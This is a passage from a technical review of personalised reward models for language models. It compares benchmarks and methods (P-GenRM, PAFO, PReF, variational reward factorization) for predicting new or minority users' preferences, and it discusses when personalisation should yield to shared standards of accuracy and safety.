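Three of the earlier personalised methods score 5 to 10 points below the unpersonalised reward model on both datasets. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' findings on PRISM. Before the extra averaging, P-GenRM beats the unpersonalised model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, its lead on Chatbot Arena shrinks to 2.3 points, and each of the two scores has a standard error of about 1.7.

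Some of P-GenRM's lead may come from reasoning at length before scoring, which would help even without information about the user. But one of its variants comes close to the control that the FSPO study lacked. When Zhang and colleagues scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The user's own choices therefore contained information that similar users' choices didn't. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena also rose with the number of past choices, from 59.8% with one to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, so the unpersonalised model would have been the better option with fewer than three.

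The similar users contribute less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Adding eight of them to 16 of the user's own scores raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. Adding 16 more of the user's own scores instead raised it by nearly as much, 1.7 and 1.0 points. Much of the benefit may come from averaging out noise.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test for unseen users with little history, using LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Six language models answered the questions. No human chose between the answers. Instead, three models, two of which had also written answers, scored every answer against a list of what the asker needed. The researchers ranked the six models by total score, then measured how closely each reward model's ranking matched this one. P-GenRM, trained only on the PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, had an average rank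 correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

That lead is tiny. With six items, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.057. The averages cover three subject areas, so a difference of 0.019 amounts to one such swap in one area. A reward model could also pass the test while ignoring who asked the questions, by recognising which of the six models generally write better answers.

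### Preferences taken from what people asked for

*Personalized RewardBench* uses the same Stack Exchange material differently. Its 2,830 questions come from different users. A language model turned each asker's written explanation of what they wanted to know into a list of about five points that a good answer should cover, and people checked these lists. Gemini-3-Flash then wrote one answer that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark counts the first as preferred. The needs come from real people, but the askers never chose between the answers.

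Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. For covering the asker's points, preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and rejected answers 1.4 to 1.5. Rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every subject area. This smaller difference in general quality contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the answers differ only in how well they suit the asker, and it means a judge can sometimes find the preferred answer without knowing anything about the asker.

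The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the preferred answer in 72.4% to 75.9% of pairs, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 67.3% to 73.6% and GPT-5.1 reached 65.5% to 70.9%. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the answers, which may have helped it.

The models had no user profile and had to guess the asker's needs from the question alone, so their 76% ceiling does not show a failure to personalise. A good guess about what a typical asker wants was right about three quarters of the time, and information about the user could help with the rest. With the asker's actual list of points, accuracy was nearly perfect.

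A user's history was much less useful than that list. Adding the asker's earlier questions directly to the prompt lowered accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict from this history which points the asker would care about. With these predictions, reward models regained the lost accuracy and often scored higher than they did without a profile. This fits the earlier finding that models use a stated preference better than one they have to infer. It also suggests that real histories are hard to use because most of a person's earlier questions are irrelevant to the current one.

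### Preferences that change with the situation

A simulated user who likes short answers usually likes them in every situation, but a real person may want a short answer while driving and a long one at a desk. A model with an accurate record of someone's past choices can therefore still misjudge what they want if they made those choices in a different situation.

Kim and colleagues built 756 interaction histories to test this. Each contains eight earlier conversations in which the user reveals preferences indirectly, by criticising the assistant's drafts. In one history, a researcher revising a paper wants to emphasise classical methods when working with Dr Chen and computational methods when working with Dr Park. The model then gets a new request that mentions the situation but not the preference. In one task it has to state the preference that applies, and in another it has to write an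 answer that satisfies it.

A third of the histories also contain an opposite preference in a different situation, and another third contain a preference that the user later reversed. To score a model's statement, GPT-4o splits it and the true preference into short checklists. Precision is the share of the model's points that the true preference supports, and recall is the share of the true preference's points that appear in the model's statement, with partial matches counting half.

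Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. When Kim and colleagues removed the irrelevant conversations, precision rose to 69.6% and recall to 84.5%, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right part of the history. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst responses, 86% relied on a preference from the wrong situation. Writing suitable answers was much less of a problem. DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 9.66 out of 10 when it was given the true preference, compared with 7.68 when it had to infer the preference.

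Most models did better when the user had changed their mind than when two situations called for opposite preferences. This may reflect a tendency to favour recent conversations rather than skill at tracking change. Kim and colleagues found that models did better whenever the relevant conversations came near the end of the history. After a change of mind, the current preference is usually the most recent one, so a model can get it right by favouring recent conversations.

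All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also simulated the users, who kept giving feedback until they were fully satisfied. Many real people wouldn't have the patience to do that. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers edited about 9% of the histories by hand.

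Some evidence from real people suggests that situations matter. Zhang and colleagues had o3 predict recorded choices using either one fixed persona per user or a new persona and criteria for each question. The second method raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.9% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, the increase from 67.7% to 69.1% was within the margin of error.

### From one topic to another

A model that has learned people's views on one topic may be able to predict their views on another, if the two are related. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this for groups, using Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The model predicted what share of respondents chose each option. It received no information about any individual, so the study did not test context-conditioned alignment.

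Jo fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its error by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move between answer options, and how far, to match the shares of real people who chose each one. On held-out questions chosen at random, fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo then trained separate models on eight topics and tested each on the others. They had lower error than the original model in all but one of these tests. The gains were largest for the models trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and for the model trained on technology companies and tested on everyday uses of technology.

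Part of this transfer may come from correcting the model's overconfidence rather than from learning about opinions. The original model puts too much probability on one option, and fine-tuning on any topic can teach it to spread probability more evenly. Jo found that applying a single such correction to every question, without fine-tuning, reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on the random split. Comparing the cross-topic models with this corrected model would show how much they had learned about the links between topics.

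Even real links between topics in a population may not help a model predict an individual's views. A model could learn that 54% of Americans consider education spending a top priority and that 30% distrust a certain institution without learning how much the two groups overlap. Adapting to a new user requires information about that overlap.

### How new were the people's preferences?

The human data includes many new people, but none of these researchers selected people because their preferences were absent from training.

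| Study | Source of the preferences | Degree of novelty tested |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, human study | Participants' own choices | New people from familiar demographic groups; preference types unknown |
| Singh and colleagues, PRISM | Participants' own scores | New people from the same pool; preference types unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM and Chatbot Arena | Users' own scores and votes | New comparisons; the test of unseen users was separate |
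| Zhang and colleagues, LaMP-QA | Askers' needs, scored by language models | New people, but a model could ignore who they were |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Askers' needs, with answers written to fit or miss them | One question per person; main scores used no user context |
| Jo | Survey answers from a population | New topics, no individual users |

Singh and colleagues' design could be extended to measure how much each participant differs from the personas. A labelling model could answer, as each persona, the questions that participants answered first, and the researchers could then find the persona that agrees most with each participant. Nine questions are too few, because they allow only 512 patterns of choices. If 1,500 personas chose at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one matched a given participant exactly. With 50 questions, the best match by luck would agree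 on only about 36 or 37. Participants whose best match was no better than that might be of a type the personas don't cover. The researchers could repeat some questions to rule out careless answering, then report these participants' win rate separately.

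## Which new users are served badly, and what can be done?

Suppose a model predicts 75% of the choices of 95 users and 40% of the choices of five others. Its average accuracy is 73.25%, and nobody could tell from that figure that a coin flip would be more accurate for five of the users. If an update raises accuracy to 76% for the 95 users and lowers it to 25% for the other five, the average rises to 73.45%, and a developer who looks only at the average will keep the update.

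### Why common preferences win

Training on average loss involves the same trade-off, which recommender-system researchers noticed early. In *Personalized Adaptive Meta Learning for Cold-start User Preference Prediction*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2020) studied using MAML, the algorithm behind meta reward modeling, to predict a new user's tastes from a few ratings. They consider two groups that make up shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the users and have preferences represented by the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$.

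With squared error, the best starting point for MAML's gradient step is the weighted average $p_1x_1+p_2x_2$. A step of size $\alpha$ then multiplies everyone's remaining distance by $|1-2\alpha|$, which leaves these errors:

$$|1-2\alpha|\,p_2\,|x_1-x_2| \;\text{ for group 1}, \qquad |1-2\alpha|\,p_1\,|x_1-x_2| \;\text{ for group 2}.$$

If group 1 makes up 95% of users, the prediction for group 2 is 19 times as far off as the prediction for group 1, both before and after the step.

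On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, an existing MAML method had a mean squared error of 1.413 for "major" users and 1.506 for "minor" ones, about 7% higher. Yu and colleagues define minor users by features such as age, occupation and browsing history, so this is only indirect evidence about rare preferences. Someone with a rare occupation may like ordinary films. To serve minor users better, they give each user a separate step size, estimated from the user's features and from similar users, and they report lower errors for both groups. A larger step helps a user who is far from the starting point but also magnifies the effect of a careless rating.

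In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in personalised reward models. They simulated 100 PersonalLLM users, nearly all close copies of a single reward model, and defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the others agreed with least often. In a second dataset, DSP, 500 simulated users each prefer one of five styles of answer. Of these users, 60% prefer academic answers, 25% prefer business-like answers, and 5% prefer each of three rarer styles. P-RLHF, one of the methods tested, learns a vector for each user and takes some of the user's past choices as input.

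| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, rare styles | DSP, common styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised baseline | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority data weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
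| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Over all PersonalLLM users, group preference optimization scored 80.6%, 2.6 points below the unpersonalised baseline, but for the minority it was 22.7 points below. On DSP, each comparison sets the user's favourite style against one of the other four, chosen at random. For a user with a rare style, a model that always ranks the two common styles first will lose half of these comparisons and win about half of the rest. Its accuracy will be about 25%, which explains the scores near 30%.

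All these users supplied training data, so their preferences were rare but not new. The results for the PersonalLLM minority are also noisy, because its 15 members had 20 test comparisons each. PAFO beat reweighting in that group by five comparisons out of 300.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy for each of eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. An unpersonalised reward model failed this user, but one trained only on their data served them well. A shared model with a learned vector for each user was only partly successful. Group preference optimization adapted best in a separate test with 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user, but it did worst for the PersonalLLM minority in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Users in the Zhao test supplied only 20 training comparisons each, which may explain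 part of the difference.

### Estimating uncertainty about the user

A model that knows little about a user could at least avoid being confident. Lee and colleagues built this into variational reward factorization, the method whose results on PersonalLLM and PRISM came up earlier. Its encoder turns each context pair into a normal distribution over positions, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and combines them into one distribution for the user:

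$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Pairs with a small variance count for more. The method also learns $K$ reference distributions, called bases, each with its own reward function. It gives each basis a weight $w_k$ for the user, and the weight is larger when the basis is closer to the user's distribution.

For a pair of answers, let $\Delta_k$ be the reward gap according to basis $k$. The method computes the weighted mean and variance of these gaps, and predicts the user's choice from both:

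$$\mu_\Delta=\sum_k w_k\Delta_k, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2=\sum_k w_k(\Delta_k-\mu_\Delta)^2, \qquad P=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a user has equal weights on two bases, one with a gap of 3 and the other with a gap of −1. The mean gap is 1 and the variance is 4, so the predicted probability is 65%. If the variance were ignored, it would be 73%.

The square root never changes the sign of the mean, so for given weights the model still predicts the same choice, but with less confidence. It also means that the model learns less during training from a comparison on which the user's bases disagree. This second effect seems to matter a lot, because when the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss replaced this formula, accuracy for unseen users fell from 95.1% to 92.5% on PersonalLLM and from 61.6% to 58.1% on PRISM.

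These are the accuracies for unseen users, with nearly single-model users ($\alpha=0.001$) for PersonalLLM and 150 training comparisons per seen annotator for the Reddit summaries:

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised baseline | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
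| Variational reward factorization | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

The method's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies in most settings. On PRISM, the average gap between the two fell from 8.4 points for the unpersonalised baseline to 2.7. On the Reddit summaries in the table, it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2. Lee and colleagues also split the unseen PRISM users by how uncertain the model was about them, and their method did best in every group. They did not split users by how rare their preferences were.

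### Choosing informative questions

If uncertainty comes from having too few choices, a developer can pick questions that reduce it quickly. PReF does this, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, explain. It fits the user's weights $\lambda$ on its shared reward functions again after every answer. For a possible next question, let $\phi$ be the list of differences between the two answers, one for each reward function. PReF's uncertainty about the user's reaction is proportional to

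$$\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}, \qquad H=\sum_s \sigma'(\lambda^\top\phi_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top+\beta I,$$

where the sum runs over the questions already asked, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the choice formula, and $\beta$ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. $H$ records how much the past questions have revealed in each direction.

Suppose the functions measure brevity and warmth, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the first four questions each compared a short answer with a long one of equal warmth. If the estimated weights are still near zero, each question adds about 0.25 to the brevity entry of $H$. After four questions, that entry is about 1.1, while the warmth entry is still 0.1. A unit difference in warmth is now more than three times as uncertain as one in brevity, so PReF generates a warm answer and a cold one of the same length and asks the user to choose between them.

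Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. On a dataset of simulated users with two tastes each, PReF's answers beat the original model's 77% of the time after a new user had made five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Variational preference learning started at 78% but stopped improving at 80%. PReF scored poorly for unseen users in the test by Lee and colleagues, but each of those users came with a fixed set of nine comparisons, so the result is not evidence against choosing questions.

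In a study with 28 volunteers, PReF learned from each person's first 15 choices. On the next 15 questions, volunteers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). PReF's answers were rewritten versions of GPT-4o's, so some volunteers may have preferred them because of the rewriting itself rather than the tailoring. Like the FSPO study, this one had no control with answers tailored to somebody else.

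Choosing questions only helps locate a user among the preferences the model can already represent. If two answers differ in their citations but not in brevity or warmth, $\phi$ is zero and so is PReF's uncertainty. PReF would therefore never ask the question that reveals what a user who cares about sources wants. Random questions would sometimes reveal it, so a developer should include a few. A profile can also be too simple because it treats a user's preferences as the same in every task and context, an assumption that *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) lists among its limitations.

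### Low uncertainty does not mean a good fit

Variational reward factorization has a similar limitation. It computes each context pair's variance from that pair alone, so the user's variance, $\sigma_u^2$, does not depend on whether the pairs contradict one another. Two pairs at positions −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1, give the user a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, as do two pairs at 0 with the same variances. Every additional pair lowers the user's variance, even if no single position fits all the choices.

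The uncertainty in the score can also vanish for an unusual user. Suppose two bases lie at −1 and 1 on a line and have the same spread. The weights depend on the difference between the user's squared distances to the bases, and this difference grows as she moves outward. With a scale of 1 in the weighting formula, a user at 0.5 has 88% of her weight on the nearer basis, and a user at 3 has more than 99.99%. With nearly all the weight on one basis, $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is close to zero, so the model treats the distant user as a typical example of that basis. (A user who is equally far from both bases keeps equal weights, however far away she is.)

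A developer therefore needs to check separately whether the inferred preference predicts choices that the model has not used. Suppose the user who always picks the better-cited answer makes 16 choices. The model uses eight of them and, as in the earlier examples, wrongly infers that she prefers long answers. For each of the other eight, it then predicts an 88% chance that she will pick the longer answer. The better-cited answer is the longer one in only four of these comparisons, so the model gets four right. If she did prefer long answers that consistently, the model would do this badly about 1% of the time.

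The developer can also compare the personalised prediction $P$ with the unpersonalised one $P_0$ on the held-back choices $V$:

$$S=\sum_{j\in V}\log\frac{P(y_j^+\succ y_j^-\mid C)}{P_0(y_j^+\succ y_j^-)}.$$

A positive $S$ means the context helped. If the unpersonalised model gives 50% for each of her choices, $S$ is $4\log(0.88/0.5)+4\log(0.12/0.5)\approx-3.4$, so the developer should stop using the inferred preference. A user who picked the longer answer seven times out of eight would have an $S$ of 2.5. This rule is a proposal based on the reasoning above, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues tested it.

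The more newcomers fit a known type, the stronger the evidence of a misfit must be. If 99% fit, an $S$ of −3.4 lowers the odds that the inferred preference is right from 99 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and a few more choices would be worth collecting. The check is also harder with real people, because even a well-fitted model may predict only some of their choices. If it predicts 65% of them, it will get four or fewer out of eight right 29% of the time. A developer would need about 65 held-back choices to distinguish 65% accuracy from 50% with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a misfit.

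The held-back comparisons must also distinguish the user's preference from other features of the answers, such as length. If the better-cited answer were longer in all eight, a model that favored longer answers would pass the check but fail when a shorter answer had better sources.

### What falling back costs

When the check fails, the simplest response is to ignore the context and use the unpersonalised model. For unseen PersonalLLM users, that model would have done better on average than variational preference learning, PAL or LoRe. Switching to unpersonalised behaviour doesn't require a second model. Dong and colleagues describe a reward model trained partly on each user's vector and partly on a vector for a generic user, so a developer could use the generic vector when the personal one fits badly.

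But the unpersonalised model is trained mostly on common preferences. For the DSP users with rare styles, it predicted only 31.5% of choices. Falling back on this model avoids acting on false assumptions about the user, but she still gets answers based on other people's preferences. Asking her what she wants may be more useful.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much a general-purpose reward model misses. A language model wrote several candidate answers, and either a reward model or an oracle picked one. The oracle chose the candidate that shared the most wording with what the user had written. As the number of candidates grew, the oracle's picks kept improving, while the best of four reward models soon levelled off. Some of the oracle's advantage is luck, since a larger set of candidates is bound to include one that overlaps more with any given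 text. However, a small ranking model given the user's history also beat all four reward models on all nine datasets. Part of the gap could therefore be closed, although the ranking model may have learned the typical style of each dataset as well as each user's tastes.

### Retraining on the users it failed

Developers can also use failed checks to decide whose data to add to the next round of training. This can be slow when a preference is rare. If one person in 1,000 has it, a developer needs about 20,000 newcomers to find 20 such people, and every newcomer must supply enough choices for the check.

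Further training on only the new users' data makes the model less accurate for everyone else. When Zhao and colleagues continued training P-RLHF on minority users only, minority accuracy on PersonalLLM rose from 70.3% to 86.7%, but majority accuracy fell from 89.3% to 74.5%. On DSP, accuracy for the rare styles rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, but accuracy for the common ones fell from 78.4% to 49.4%.

PAFO tries to keep both sets of abilities in one model:

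1. Train a model on everyone's data. Because common preferences dominate that data, this model serves as the specialist for the majority.
2. Continue training a copy on each minority group's data to get a specialist for that group.
3. For every training comparison, take the reward gap given by the specialist for that user's group.
4. Starting from one of the minority specialists, train a single model to match those gaps as well as the users' real choices.

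PAFO's finished model can be used without identifying which group a user belongs to. It improved on P-RLHF for minority and majority users in both datasets, but it kept only 29% of the minority specialist's gain on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP. In one example, a user who likes literary answers asks what a successful job hunt requires. P-RLHF assigns a 2% probability that the user prefers the answer in verse to a plain list, while PAFO assigns 66%.

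Giving minority data 1.1 to 1.3 times as much weight is simpler and did nearly as well on PersonalLLM, although on DSP it lowered scores by two points for users with common styles. Both approaches require the developer to know during training which users belong to a minority. Zhao and colleagues could work this out because they had built the users and could calculate how each would judge any pair of answers. Real users rarely judge the same answers, so a developer would have to estimate who has unusual preferences, and the estimate would be least reliable for people who had made few choices.

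### Preferences that a model should not follow

A model can infer a preference correctly and still do harm by acting on it. Suppose a user always prefers answers that agree with his mistaken belief about how much of a medicine is safe. A conditioned model that has learned this will predict his choices well and give him dangerous advice. Shirali and colleagues argue that one policy for everyone may be preferable when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

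Dong and colleagues found a drawback of this kind. They took a reward model that already did well on tests of safety and reasoning, and trained copies of it on the choices of individual simulated users. The copies predicted those choices better, but their scores on those tests fell by as much as 20%. Training on the Reddit summaries, on which annotators mostly agreed, barely changed the scores. This suggests further training alone doesn't cause the loss, although the datasets differ in other ways too. None of the simulated users had asked for unsafe answers, so a developer can't prevent this loss just by screening out harmful preferences.

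Somebody has to decide what counts as true or safe, and Dong and colleagues object that a fairly small group of researchers and organisations now sets the targets of alignment. They see personalisation as a way to share that power. A developer who overrides every unusual preference in the name of safety would recreate the problem. But Dong and colleagues also warn that personalised models could create filter bubbles and deepen political divisions, so they don't conclude that a model should follow every preference.

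The two positions are compatible if limits depend on the effects of following a preference rather than on how few people hold it. Wanting answers in verse is rare but harmless, whereas many users may want flattering falsehoods. A developer could let context control style, detail and emphasis, and apply the same standards of accuracy and safety to every user. Some cases would still be hard, because choosing what to emphasise can mislead people without stating anything false. Users can also have legitimate reasons to want wrong answers, as the quiz writer mentioned earlier does, so the model has to consider why a user wants something as well as what they want.
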